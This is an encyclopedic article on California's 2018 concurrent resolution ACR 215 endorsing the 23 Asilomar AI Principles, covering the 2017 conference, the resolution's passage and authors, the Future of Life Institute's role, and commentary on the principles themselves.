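# California's 2018 Resolution Endorsing the Asilomar AI Principles

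## The Asilomar AI Principles and the kind of resolution that endorsed them

Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 (ACR 215) is a statement of opinion that both houses of the California Legislature adopted in 2018. It endorses the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which are short statements on how people should research, build and govern artificial intelligence. Researchers, executives and academics agreed on the principles in January 2017 at a conference in Asilomar, California. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from powerful technologies, organized the conference and has promoted the principles ever since.

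Most of the principles deal with matters such as safety, privacy and the sharing of benefits, but a few mention existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future), superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all fields) and recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better versions of themselves). The Legislature endorsed all the principles in a resolution that creates no law. Legislators tried to build on the endorsement in 2019 and to renew it in 2023, and in 2024 the Legislature began considering binding rules for the most capable AI models. The main question about the 2018 resolution is whether it influenced any of these later efforts.

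### The conference and the drafting

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical article on the principles, lists among FLI's founders the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre and Viktoriya Krakovna of the AI company DeepMind. In 2015 the institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. That work led to two open letters, one on beneficial AI and one on autonomous weapons, which tens of thousands of people signed, according to the *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (Future of Life Institute, 2017). The Asilomar meeting was the sequel to the Puerto Rico conference.

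Asilomar was already known in science policy for a 1975 conference. That February, about 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, met there to work out how research on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) could resume after a voluntary moratorium. Their recommendations on containment became National Institutes of Health funding guidelines the next year, as Blue and Hogan recount. "Asilomar" has since been shorthand for scientists who see a danger in their own work and write the rules for it themselves.

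Sources disagree on how many people attended in 2017. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) lists 146 participants, while its *FLI December 2017 Newsletter* (2017) gives more than 200. Blue and Hogan give over 1,000, which is far higher than either figure and may have been confused with the number of people who later signed. The annual report's exact count seems the safest.

The conference's attendees came from many fields. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), written by a blogger with no background in programming, describes a car ride from the airport shared by two computer science professors, the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and a United Nations chemical weapons inspector. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, recalled that the speakers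 and guests included the economist Jeffrey Sachs, Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organizers began drafting the principles well before the meeting. They read existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology. They then looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of draft principles. Before anyone arrived, they surveyed the invitees for corrections and additions and revised the draft heavily.

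At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, improved some, added several new ones and in a few cases wrote competing versions of the same principle. All the attendees were then asked in a final survey how much they supported each version. FLI kept only what at least 90% of participants supported, or about 132 people by the annual report's headcount. Twenty-three principles met that threshold.

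The principles therefore drew partly on earlier work. The technology site Gizmodo named three previous efforts, by the IEEE Standards Association (the standards body of the main engineers' society), Stanford University's long-running AI100 study and the White House, and judged them either too narrow or too general. Lin said he signed because FLI had made "something like a meta-analysis" of the existing proposals rather than adding another competing list.

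A 90% threshold favors statements that people can read in different ways, and the organizers knew it. When Gizmodo suggested to Aguirre that the first principle, which asks for "beneficial intelligence", is vague, he answered that FLI hoped people would interpret it in many ways. He cared that developers should think about benefit at all. That aim is reasonable for a text addressed to researchers, but it is more awkward when a legislature adopts the text as a guide to policy, since two legislators can endorse the same principle and draw opposite conclusions about a bill.

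### The principles and their signatories

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three parts. The first contains five principles on research issues, including one that teams developing AI should cooperate so that competition does not lead them to cut corners on safety. The second contains thirteen on ethics and values, including one that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. The third contains five on longer-term issues, including one that systems designed to improve or copy themselves recursively must be subject to strict safety and control measures. People tend to associate the institute with these longer-term principles, which are a minority of the list but have the strongest wording. The word "must" appears in two of the five and in only one of the other eighteen.

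FLI put the list online as an open letter that anyone could sign. Signatures came quickly at first and then slowed. Within weeks of the conference, Gizmodo counted nearly 2,300 signatories, including 880 AI or robotics researchers. By December 2017, FLI's newsletter reported over 1,200 AI researchers and 2,500 others, and its February 2018 annual report gave the number of researchers as 1,273.

Early signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, as well as the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, and Francesca Rossi of IBM. In August 2018, the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) also named DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, Jeff Dean of Google and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell among the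 signatories, and it claimed the endorsement of research leaders at Facebook, Apple and OpenAI.

The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) cites these numbers in a recital, which states that more than 1,200 of "the world's leading AI researchers" had endorsed the list by March 2018. This matches FLI's count. "Leading" certainly fits some of the researchers who signed, but it is a generous description of all of them.

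A signatory could still have reservations about a principle. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed and accepted the principle that warns against assuming an upper limit on what AI will be able to do, but he told FLI that it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He worried far more about job losses and about terrorists using an AI system for their own ends. FLI published his reservation beside the principle, along with the opposite view from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Yampolskiy thought safety research should assume maximally capable AI, much as cryptographers plan for the worst case.

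### The criticism that a small invited group wrote the list

The Asilomar conference was by invitation only. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher whom FLI had invited to Puerto Rico in 2015 but not to Asilomar, was one of the first to object to the principles, and he refused to sign them. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) pointed out that the principles call for transparency only when an AI system has caused harm or takes part in a judicial decision. He wanted developers to disclose the purpose and workings of every advanced system. Otherwise, he argued, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and settle their ambiguities fairly. He and two colleagues had published an article on the point in 2016, and he wrote that any of them could have pressed for such a principle if FLI had invited them.

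Hibbard's case shows that the guest list limited which arguments the participants heard. His presence might not have changed the outcome, though. His principle would have needed the support of nine in ten participants, many of whom were industry researchers, and he expected objections that disclosure would help malicious developers and deprive companies of their competitive advantage.

Blue and Hogan argue more broadly that FLI published the talks and the principles but gave the wider public no chance to shape the agenda. They name several well-known critics of the AI industry who neither attended the conference nor signed the principles, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Emily Bender. They also object that people and institutions with money in AI coordinated the 2017 meeting, while publicly funded scientists had led the 1975 conference on which it was modeled. Paul Berg, the biochemist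 who organized the earlier conference, had warned in 2008 that this kind of self-governance comes too late once corporate scientists dominate a field. Blue and Hogan see the result as an agenda that promotes longtermism (the view that protecting people in the distant future is a leading moral priority) at the expense of people whom AI already harms.

The complaint about present harms is partly justified, since none of the 23 principles mentions bias or discrimination, which were already prominent subjects of AI research in 2017. But the longer-term principles make up less than a quarter of the list, and the others cover privacy, accountability and shared prosperity. The session descriptions Blue and Hogan quote do not support their claim that much of the program dealt with ways to circumvent regulation. One is about how to update legal systems and treaties to keep pace with AI.

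Aguirre had explained the organizers' reasons to Gizmodo in 2017, long before that article appeared. FLI wanted "a very diverse set of stakeholders" but also wanted to ground the process in the knowledge of developers, who understood what the systems could do and where they were heading. The institute still defends its invitation-only meetings with a similar argument. Its short profile, *Asilomar AI Principles*, states the belief that meetings of experts from industry and academia can improve common understanding.

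The two sides mean different things by diversity. FLI brought together an unusual range of professions. Its critics wanted people with less stake in the technology and more experience of its effects, and the reply about expertise does not really answer that point. The objection matters for ACR 215 because the Legislature copied the list almost word for word, and so endorsed a text that no public body had drafted.

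### What a California concurrent resolution is

California's Legislature consists of an Assembly of 80 members and a Senate of 40. It acts mainly through bills, which are draft laws that both houses must pass before they go to the governor. It also adopts resolutions, which express its will or opinion. Capitol Weekly's *Resolutions used in the California Legislature* explains that resolutions do not have the force of law and do not go to the governor. *Drafting Considerations for a California Legislative Resolution* (Micheli, 2020) adds that every type of resolution needs only a majority vote.

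| Measure | Who must approve it | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | Both houses, then the governor (who may also let it become law unsigned; two thirds of each house can override a veto) | To make or change law |
| Concurrent resolution (ACR or SCR) | Both houses | To state the Legislature's position, request action or settle its internal business |
| Joint resolution (AJR or SJR) | Both houses | To give an opinion on a federal matter, which the Legislature forwards to Congress |
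| One-house resolution (HR or SR) | The Assembly or the Senate alone | To adopt that house's rules or express its views |

The first letter of each abbreviation shows where a resolution began, so an ACR starts in the Assembly. According to the California State Assembly's *Glossary of Legislative Terms*, a concurrent resolution takes effect when it is filed with the Secretary of State after both houses approve it. The concurrent form suited the Asilomar principles because the measure made no request of Congress and its supporters wanted both houses to back it. In August 2018, FLI announced that the "State of California" had adopted "legislation". Both terms were imprecise, because the resolution expressed the Legislature's own position, did not involve the governor, and made no law.

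Concurrent resolutions are common, and most are modest. Some adopt the two houses' shared rules. Many others mark an occasion. ACR 80 of 2019, for example, recognized a week in May as Infrastructure Week and urged Californians to observe it with suitable events. Micheli (2024), in *How Often Does the Legislature Express Its Opinion?*, counted 786 resolutions of all types in the 2017–18 session, the most in any of the eight two-year sessions he tallied. Of these, 452 were concurrent resolutions, including 286 from the Assembly, one of which was ACR 215. Because such measures spend no money and place no duty on anyone, wide support for one is weak evidence of how the same legislators would vote on a bill with the same aims.

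A resolution opens with recitals, clauses that begin with "whereas" and give the background or reasons. There are typically about six, though the rules set no limit. The resolving clauses follow, each beginning with "resolved", and only these state what the Legislature does by adopting the measure. In an Assembly concurrent resolution, the last one usually directs the chief clerk to send copies to the author for distribution. In California, the author is the legislator who introduces the measure, called the sponsor in Congress and many other states. Other members can show their support by adding their names as coauthors.

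## How the resolution was introduced and passed in 2018

### The Assembly's first hearing on AI

On March 6, 2018, a month before the resolution existed, the Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and its Select Committee on Emerging Technologies and Innovation held a joint informational hearing on AI, where legislators listen to witnesses but do not vote. Ed Chau, a Democrat from Monterey Park, chaired both committees. The hearing was the Assembly's first on AI, according to the Arcadia Chamber of Commerce's *Assembly Committees Convenes First Informational Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, and Chau said he planned to hold more. The Little Hoover Commission, an independent state oversight agency, had begun its own study of AI in January.

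In *Identifying the Promises and Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a background paper explaining the purpose of the hearing, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that academics and technology companies had led the discussion of AI so far, and that government arguably needed to take a more active part. They listed questions for legislators: what the technology might look like in five or ten years; whether its harms would fall more heavily on some races, genders, regions or kinds of job; whether the common law could be extended to the disputes AI would cause; and how the state could protect people from unemployment, bias and loss of privacy without hindering innovation. The staff conceded that the right solutions might not exist yet.

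None of these questions concerned superintelligence or human extinction. The staff came closest in a footnote that defined artificial general intelligence as software that does not yet exist but would adapt to new tasks much as humans do. They mentioned the "robot apocalypse" only as something from the movies.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection invited twelve witnesses, including representatives of the Teamsters, the California Labor Federation, Adobe, the delivery company Postmates, the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California and the state's police chiefs. Nobody from the Future of Life Institute was on the agenda. The agenda lists Kevin Kiley as the committee's vice-chair.

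Kiley introduced ACR 215 thirty days later. The hearing may have encouraged him, since he and the committee staff both wanted legislators to join a discussion that researchers and companies had been having without them. But the resolution's contents came from elsewhere. For instance, it omits the staff's concern about biased algorithms, which they illustrated with the software some courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit more crimes.

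### Why Kiley took up the subject

Kiley was a Republican from Granite Bay, a suburb of Sacramento, who had won his seat in 2016 and belonged to the Legislature's technology caucus. Around the time he introduced the measure, he explained his reasons to Nick-Kearney in *Kiley*, an interview with the government technology site Techwire. He said AI had come up during his time in the Legislature, but "always in a fairly limited and narrow way". He expected coming advances to "shake the foundations of just about every policy area", and he wanted to put the issues "on people's radar".

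He also justified the resolution by saying that the principles themselves call for dialogue with legislators. He was paraphrasing the third principle, which recommends "constructive and healthy exchange" between AI researchers and policymakers. He meant the resolution to start that exchange. He cited the well-known people who had signed the principles to show that the principles deserved attention.

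When the measure passed, Kiley added an economic argument. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute published on August 31, he said the endorsement would help "reinforce California's competitive edge" in AI while making sure that the benefits were widespread. As a Republican, Kiley could comfortably support the measure because it praised a California industry, relied on a text that the industry's researchers had signed, and imposed no regulations.

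Kiley took a similar view of other technology policy. After his re-election that November, he told Techwire that he wanted the state to "take full advantage of the tremendous possibilities of AI". He also warned that badly drafted privacy bills could set vague standards and lead to "frivolous litigation". The Asilomar principles are also vague, but the resolution endorsing them gives no one grounds to sue.

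Kiley may also have had tactical reasons for proposing a statement of values rather than a mandate. Republicans held only 25 of the Assembly's 80 seats, so he needed Democratic votes to pass anything, and those are easier to win for a statement. But he called ACR 215 "only the first step" in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 459* (2019), an analysis of one of his later bills.

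### From introduction to filing

The resolution took five months to pass. The dates and votes below come from the California Legislature's history of the measure. The length of each discussion comes from *ACR 215* (2018), an entry in the legislative hearings database of the news organization CalMatters.

| Date in 2018 | Stage | Result | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 5 | Kiley introduces ACR 215 | | |
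| June 19 | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | 10–0 | 20 minutes |
| June 25 | Assembly floor | Adopted, with no count published | 6 minutes |
| August 14 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 5–0, two not voting | 31 minutes |
| August 30 | Senate floor | 39–0, one not voting | 5 minutes |
| September 7 | Filing with the Secretary of State | Resolution Chapter 206 | |

On April 30 the Assembly referred the measure to the privacy committee, where Kiley was vice-chair. All ten members voted for it on June 19. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2018) lists seven Democrats, including Chau, and three Republicans: Kiley, Catharine Baker and Jay Obernolte.

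The full Assembly adopted the resolution on June 25, almost certainly by voice vote, in which members call out "aye" or "no" together and the clerks record no names. Unlike a bill, a resolution like this one does not need a recorded roll call on the floor. The Legislature published counts for the two committee votes and the Senate floor vote but none for the Assembly floor vote. Another resolution passed the Assembly the same day, also without a count, according to LegiPlex (2018), a database of legislative histories. Techwire later reported that both houses had passed ACR 215 unanimously. The Senate roll call supports this, apart from one senator who did not vote, but the Assembly record shows only that no opposition was recorded.

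In the Senate, the measure went first to the Rules Committee, which decides where each measure will be heard. Resolutions often go from there straight to the floor. One that LegiPlex lists from the same summer did so, after going only to the rules committee in the Assembly. ACR 215 instead went before a policy committee in each house, and the two committees spent a total of 51 minutes on it. That is a modest amount of time for a text that deals with privacy, autonomous weapons and existential risk, but more than a purely ceremonial resolution would need.

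Five members of the Senate Judiciary Committee voted for the resolution on August 14. Open States' *Vote on ACR 215* (2018) lists them as Democrats Hannah-Beth Jackson, Bill Monning and Bob Wieckowski and Republicans John Moorlach and Joel Anderson. Two Democrats, Henry Stern and Robert Hertzberg, did not vote. This is poor evidence that they disapproved, because California's vote records do not distinguish abstentions from absences. Hertzberg showed an interest in automated systems that same session by carrying a bill on the disclosure of bots (automated online accounts).

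Because Kiley was not a senator, Moorlach, a Republican from Costa Mesa, presented the resolution on the Senate floor on August 30, near the end of the session. The Senate passed it 39–0 and returned it to the Assembly, whose staff prepared the final copy and filed it with the Secretary of State at 3:30 p.m. on September 7.

Kiley's resolution went through four discussions without any change to its text. Open States' *ACR 215* (2018) lists an introduced version, an enrolled version (the final copy that both houses approved) and a chaptered version (the copy that the Secretary of State numbered and filed), but no amended version. Amending the principles would have been awkward, because the Legislature could hardly rewrite one and still say that it was endorsing the list that researchers had signed.

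### The 73 authors

Kiley had 72 coauthors on the resolution. Including him, the group had 51 Democrats and 22 Republicans in 2018. LegiScan counts 52 Democrats, 20 Republicans and one independent because it uses some members' later affiliations. It lists Brian Maienschein as a Democrat, but he was a Republican until 2019. It lists Chad Mayes as the independent, but Open States' *Vote on ACR 176* (2018) shows that he was still a Republican that August.

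The database also lists five of the authors as senators: Anna Caballero, Brian Dahle, Susan Eggman, Monique Limón and Melissa Melendez. They moved to the Senate later, and all five answered the Assembly's roll call on June 11, 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2018). ACR 215 therefore had no author or coauthor in the Senate, although Moorlach presented it there.

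That roll call also makes it possible to work out who did not sign. Seven of the 80 members are missing from the list of authors:

- four Democrats: Sabrina Cervantes, Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Jose Medina
- three Republicans: Travis Allen, William Brough and Steven Choi

Members of the two parties signed at similar rates, with 51 of 55 Democrats (93%) and 22 of 25 Republicans (88%) doing so. The signers included the Democratic speaker, Anthony Rendon, and Dahle, who led the Assembly's Republicans at the time. Members who did not sign did not necessarily object. Choi, for example, did not sign but belonged to the select committee that had helped to hold the March hearing.

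These numbers are less impressive than they look, because most of the coauthors probably signed late. The Legislature's history has a single entry for changes to the list, "Coauthors revised", dated June 25, the day of the Assembly floor vote. Gabriel and another coauthor, Luz Rivas, must have signed late, since they joined the Assembly on June 11, two months after Kiley introduced the measure. Members of the Assembly commonly add their names to a popular resolution when it reaches the floor. The California Target Book (2018), a guide to the state's politics, includes another resolution from that year with a long list of coauthors and a revision on the day of adoption.

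Legislators can add their names as coauthors on the floor with little effort and without having read the text closely. FLI's Anthony Aguirre thanked the coauthors for "their foresight on this critical matter", but this praise was probably too generous to many of them. The list of coauthors is better evidence that AI had not yet become a partisan subject in Sacramento in June 2018, since members of both parties saw no risk in attaching their names to a statement about it.

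### What the Future of Life Institute did

In California politics, a measure's "sponsor" is the outside group that asks a legislator to introduce it, often supplying a draft. FLI did not claim that role when it announced the measure's passage, though it would be an obvious candidate because it wanted governments to endorse the principles. It credited Kiley with leading the effort, and Aguirre thanked him for "leading the charge". Neither the announcement nor Kiley's two interviews with Techwire explain how he came across the principles or whether anyone from FLI approached him.

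There is better evidence that FLI testified. Kumar (2018), in *FLI August, 2018 Newsletter*, reported that Jessica Cussins, who led the institute's AI policy work, testified on its behalf that month at a State Senate committee hearing in Sacramento. Kumar did not name the committee or the measure, but the Judiciary Committee's hearing on August 14 was the only Senate hearing on ACR 215, and no other reason for FLI to testify in the Senate that month seems more likely. Cussins therefore probably testified in support of the resolution, though the newsletter alone does not prove it.

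Other signs of FLI's involvement are weaker. The resolution's count of signatories matches FLI's, but Kiley's staff could have taken it from the institute's published figures. The recital about the conference lists the participants (AI researchers, economists, legal scholars, ethicists and philosophers) in the same order as FLI's announcement. FLI may have supplied that wording in the spring or copied it from the resolution in August. The resolution never mentions the institute, even as the conference's organizer.

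Nick-Kearney named FLI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, as backers of the principles, which does not necessarily mean they lobbied for the resolution. Kiley's office expected other organizations and industry leaders to declare their support. Neither Techwire nor FLI reported any such declarations or any opposition.

After the resolution passed, Kumar explained that FLI's August newsletter was late because of "big news" at the end of the month. In its announcement, the institute added the California Legislature to the principles' list of endorsers. It called the vote "historic", although it acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". It also presented the vote as an example of the exchange between researchers and policymakers that the third principle recommends. This implies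 that the two sides had talked, but the institute did not describe any meeting.

Explaining what FLI hoped to gain, Cussins said that AI needed new norms to "counteract dangerous race dynamics" and that California's support would help to establish "a framework of shared values" among policymakers, researchers and others. She also encouraged other governments to endorse the principles. In the same announcement, Kiley was pleased that the resolution might help California to stay ahead in AI, whereas Cussins worried about how competition in AI would affect safety. The two aims can be compatible, and the resolution did not require anyone to choose between them, but they would conflict over a bill that slowed California's companies down for the sake of safety.

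### Why nobody voted against a text that mentions superintelligence

Legislators sometimes vote against resolutions. LegiPlex lists one from 2018 that passed the Assembly by 46 to 6 and the Senate by 29 to 4, and another that passed by 56 to 15 and 25 to 11. A "no" vote would have been an ordinary way for a member to show strong dislike of the Asilomar principles.

But unanimous votes were also common, especially at the end of the session. On the day the Senate voted 39–0 for ACR 215, it adopted at least two other resolutions by the same margin and another by 38–0. It also voted 39–0 for ACR 279, according to LegiPlex. The California Assembly Rules Committee's *Rules Committee Agenda* (2018) describes ACR 279 as encouraging Californians to eat more "healthy plant-based foods". The vote for ACR 215 therefore shows that senators found the resolution uncontroversial, but it doesn't show how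 much they cared about it.

There was little to oppose in the resolution because it had no costs. The California Legislature's lawyers marked it as not needing review by a fiscal committee, so it skipped the stage at which members consider a proposal's cost. The technology industry might have resisted binding rules on recursive self-improvement, but it had no reason to lobby against a list of principles that many of its leading researchers had signed.

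The wording of the longer-term principles also makes them easy to accept. Under principle 21, people should plan for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to "their expected impact". A legislator who thinks that impact is close to zero can agree and conclude that very little planning is needed. Under principle 23, superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, and a legislator can agree with that without believing superintelligence is possible.

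Supporters did not draw attention to these principles. In his published statements that year, Kiley talked about AI's effect on every policy area, safety and human values, and California's economy. He came closest to mentioning the distant future when he referred to "long-term planning". Techwire's summary of the list featured the principles on beneficial intelligence, research funding, personal data and autonomous weapons. Even FLI did not mention extinction or superintelligence in its announcement. Its examples of AI's effects on society were facial recognition, drone surveillance and disinformation, all of which already existed in 2018.

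Supporters may have focused on present-day examples because these were more likely to persuade legislators, or simply because of what most of the 23 principles are about. Either way, the vote is weak evidence that Californian legislators in 2018 were worried about superintelligence. They endorsed a document that takes the possibility seriously, but the supporters' public statements gave them little reason to dwell on that part.

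The resolution also received little publicity. Techwire, which covers technology in state government, wrote about it around its introduction and again after the November election. FLI's late-summer newsletter lists seven recent press articles, on subjects such as military AI and autonomous weapons, and none of their headlines mentions California, though the vote came too late in August for much coverage to make that list. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was the first to hear the measure, but the contents of its *2017-2018 Legislative Summary* (2019) list more than a hundred measures from the session, including a resolution for Global Accessibility Awareness Day, and omit ACR 215.

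## What the resolution says and what it committed the state to

ACR 215 has six recitals and two resolving clauses. The fifth recital contains all 23 principles, which make up most of the resolution's length.

### The recitals

The California Legislature's *Assembly Concurrent Resolution No. 215* (2018) lists recent advances in AI in its first recital, including image and speech recognition, automated trading and "learning games from scratch". The second recital describes AI as "poised to disrupt" healthcare, law, finance, manufacturing and education in the coming decades. The third states that AI could greatly improve well-being "so long as" people develop it in a way that ensures security, reliability and agreement with human values.

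That condition is the closest the Legislature comes to a warning in its own words. The resolution's recitals do not mention accidents, misuse or extinction, and the words "existential" and "superintelligence" appear only in the list of principles the Legislature copied.

The fourth recital describes the Asilomar conference, and the fifth gives the principles. The sixth cites their endorsement by 1,200 researchers and by "leaders in government, industry, and academia". The Future of Life Institute describes the second group only as "2342 others". Some of them were certainly leaders, but anyone could sign online.

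The Legislature barely changed the principles. Principle 12 has one more comma than in FLI's version, and the three parts have become numbered sections. The resolution omits FLI's short introduction, according to which AI development guided by the principles will offer "amazing opportunities" for centuries to come. It also omits the 90% threshold, the signatories' published reservations and FLI's name.

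A procedural rule may partly explain why the resolution does not name FLI. The California Legislature's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 1* (2009), which set the two houses' joint rules for 2009–10, barred any measure from indicating that an outside person had requested it. If that rule still applied in 2018, Kiley could not have credited FLI with requesting the resolution, though he could still have named it as the conference's organizer.

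### The 23 principles

The table gives each principle's title and, in plain words, what it calls for.

| No. | Title | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research Goal | AI that is beneficial rather than "undirected" |
| 2 | Research Funding | Money for research on beneficial uses alongside investment in AI, with sample questions on robustness, automation, law and values |
| 3 | Science-Policy Link | Healthy exchange between AI researchers and policymakers |
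| 4 | Research Culture | Cooperation, trust and transparency among researchers and developers |
| 5 | Race Avoidance | Cooperation between development teams so that none skimps on safety |
| 6 | Safety | Systems that stay safe and secure for as long as they operate, with verification where feasible |
| 7 | Failure Transparency | A way to find out why an AI system caused harm |
| 8 | Judicial Transparency | Explanations that a competent human authority can audit when an autonomous system plays a part in judicial decisions |
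| 9 | Responsibility | Recognition that designers and builders share moral responsibility for the use and misuse of advanced AI |
| 10 | Value Alignment | Assurance that highly autonomous systems will act in line with human values |
| 11 | Human Values | Compatibility with human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity |
| 12 | Personal Privacy | A right for people to see, manage and control the data they generate |
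| 13 | Liberty and Privacy | No unreasonable loss of liberty when AI processes personal data |
| 14 | Shared Benefit | Benefits for as many people as possible |
| 15 | Shared Prosperity | Broad sharing of the wealth that AI creates |
| 16 | Human Control | Human choice about which decisions to hand to AI, and how |
| 17 | Non-subversion | Respect for a society's civic processes from whoever controls highly advanced AI |
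| 18 | AI Arms Race | No arms race in lethal autonomous weapons |
| 19 | Capability Caution | No strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI |
| 20 | Importance | Care and resources that match how profoundly advanced AI could change life on Earth |
| 21 | Risks | Planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected impact of AI's risks, above all catastrophic or existential ones |
| 22 | Recursive Self-Improvement | Strict safety and control measures for systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly |
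| 23 | Common Good | Superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals |

Few of the principles identify who should act. Principle 5 addresses "teams developing AI systems" and principle 9 "designers and builders", while 16 and 19 refer only to "humans" and "we". Most of the others describe a desirable outcome without specifying whether companies, researchers or governments should bring it about.

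### Races between companies and between armies

Principle 5 addresses an incentive problem. The first team to reach a breakthrough gains money, prestige and market power, so a company that spends extra months on testing may lose to one that does not. Ariel Conn interviewed signatories about the principles for FLI, and Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, described corner-cutting to her as selfishness, in which a company makes harm to everyone more likely to improve its own chance of winning. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) also quotes Elon Musk's view that companies "kind of have to race" because their competitors will crush them otherwise.

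Both descriptions can be true. A company might prefer that everyone slow down and still lose by slowing down alone. Cooperation helps only if each company can trust or check the others, and two academics Conn interviewed doubted this would be easy. The AI professor Susan Craw thought the principle would be hard to enforce except through people's acceptance of it, and the philosopher Susan Schneider pointed to countries and corporations that have an interest in secrecy. A legislature can ease the problem by imposing the same requirement on every competitor in its jurisdiction, but ACR 215 only repeated the call for voluntary cooperation.

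Principle 18 is titled "AI Arms Race" but covers only lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Dan Weld told Conn (2017), in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, that he hoped no such race would happen, but he complained that the principle lacked "any operational form". Each side in a race can blame the other while making its own weapons more accurate. Anca Dragan assumed that the remedy would be international treaties, which a state legislature cannot negotiate. In September 2026, at a New York forum that FLI cosponsored, ministers and United Nations officials were still urging governments to begin negotiating a treaty.

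### Alignment and human control

An AI system is "aligned" if it pursues what people actually want. Stuart Russell often explains the difficulty with the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold but did not mean his food or his family. An AI system can also cause harm by doing exactly what its designers asked. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides the problem into a technical part, how to build values into a system so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values to choose.

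Principle 10 calls for a solution to the technical part but treats the normative part as settled, since it refers to "human values" without specifying which ones. Roman Yampolskiy objected that people do not agree on their values and that even shared values change over time.

Conn (2017) reported in *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?* that other researchers wanted to change the wording. Yoshua Bengio found "assured" too strong, because perfect alignment may be impossible, and suggested something like "we'll do our best". Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, would have deleted "highly" from "highly autonomous", because he thought even simple autonomous systems should respect human values. The Legislature kept both words. Taken literally, the resolution supported a guarantee that Bengio doubted anyone could give, for a class of systems that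 neither the Legislature nor FLI had defined.

Principle 16 is weak in a different way, because almost nothing would violate it. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Greene pointed out to Conn (2017) that people build every AI system, so in some sense they have delegated every decision it makes. He took the principle to mean that people should choose consciously which decisions to hand over. That reading works for a walking robot, whose operator can set the destination and leave each footstep to the machine.

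It is harder with a system that can pursue a goal in many different ways. Greene compared such a system to an employee whose boss asks them to solve a problem. The boss does not add "don't murder anybody" or "don't spend all the company's money", because the employee already knows. A machine may lack this background knowledge, and then it is difficult to delegate one decision without delegating many others.

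People can also have control in name only. The University of York distinguishes between judging a system before anyone uses it and overriding the system while it runs, and notes that people can override a decision only if they have the time, knowledge and skills. John Havens of the IEEE told Conn that the most dangerous arrangement is a person supervising a system that works 99% of the time, because the person stops paying attention. This arrangement could still satisfy principle 16, because a human chose to delegate the task.

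### The five longer-term principles

Principle 19 states that there is no consensus about how capable AI can become, and it advises against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits". Weld took this as a hint that superhuman AI was near, but the literal wording is more neutral, because being certain that AI has no upper limit is also a strong assumption.

Principle 20 states that advanced AI "could represent a profound change" in the history of life and calls for "commensurate care and resources". In *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* (Conn, 2017), Walsh said the same could apply to any technology that changes society, such as the steam engine, the internet or fire. Yampolskiy thought it was impossible to over-prepare for human-level AI. If he is right, "commensurate" sets no upper limit on the resources people should spend.

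Principle 21 is the only one that mentions existential risk. It ties planning and mitigation to "expected impact", which usually means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. An unlikely catastrophe can therefore deserve more effort than a common but minor accident. Yampolskiy and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, accepted this reasoning when they spoke to Conn for *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (2017).

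Nate Soares, then the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that people should give a risk attention according to how much good the attention will do, rather than how large the risk is. A small risk that they know how to reduce may deserve more attention than a large one that they can do little about. Soares also found the principle "too vague" and proposed a version with "more teeth". His version stated that developing machines with human-level or greater abilities across many fields calls for extraordinary care, because such machines pose "enormous global accident risks" if people mishandle their development.

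Weld was happy to endorse the principle but worried that talk of existential risk would distract people from nearer dangers. He cited Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system lost $440 million in 45 minutes. That system was far less intelligent than DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, which could not hurt anyone. Weld concluded that the immediate danger depends more on what a system has the power to do than on how intelligent it is. Principle 21 is broad enough to include his concern, since it covers all "risks posed by AI systems" and a catastrophe need not involve superintelligence.

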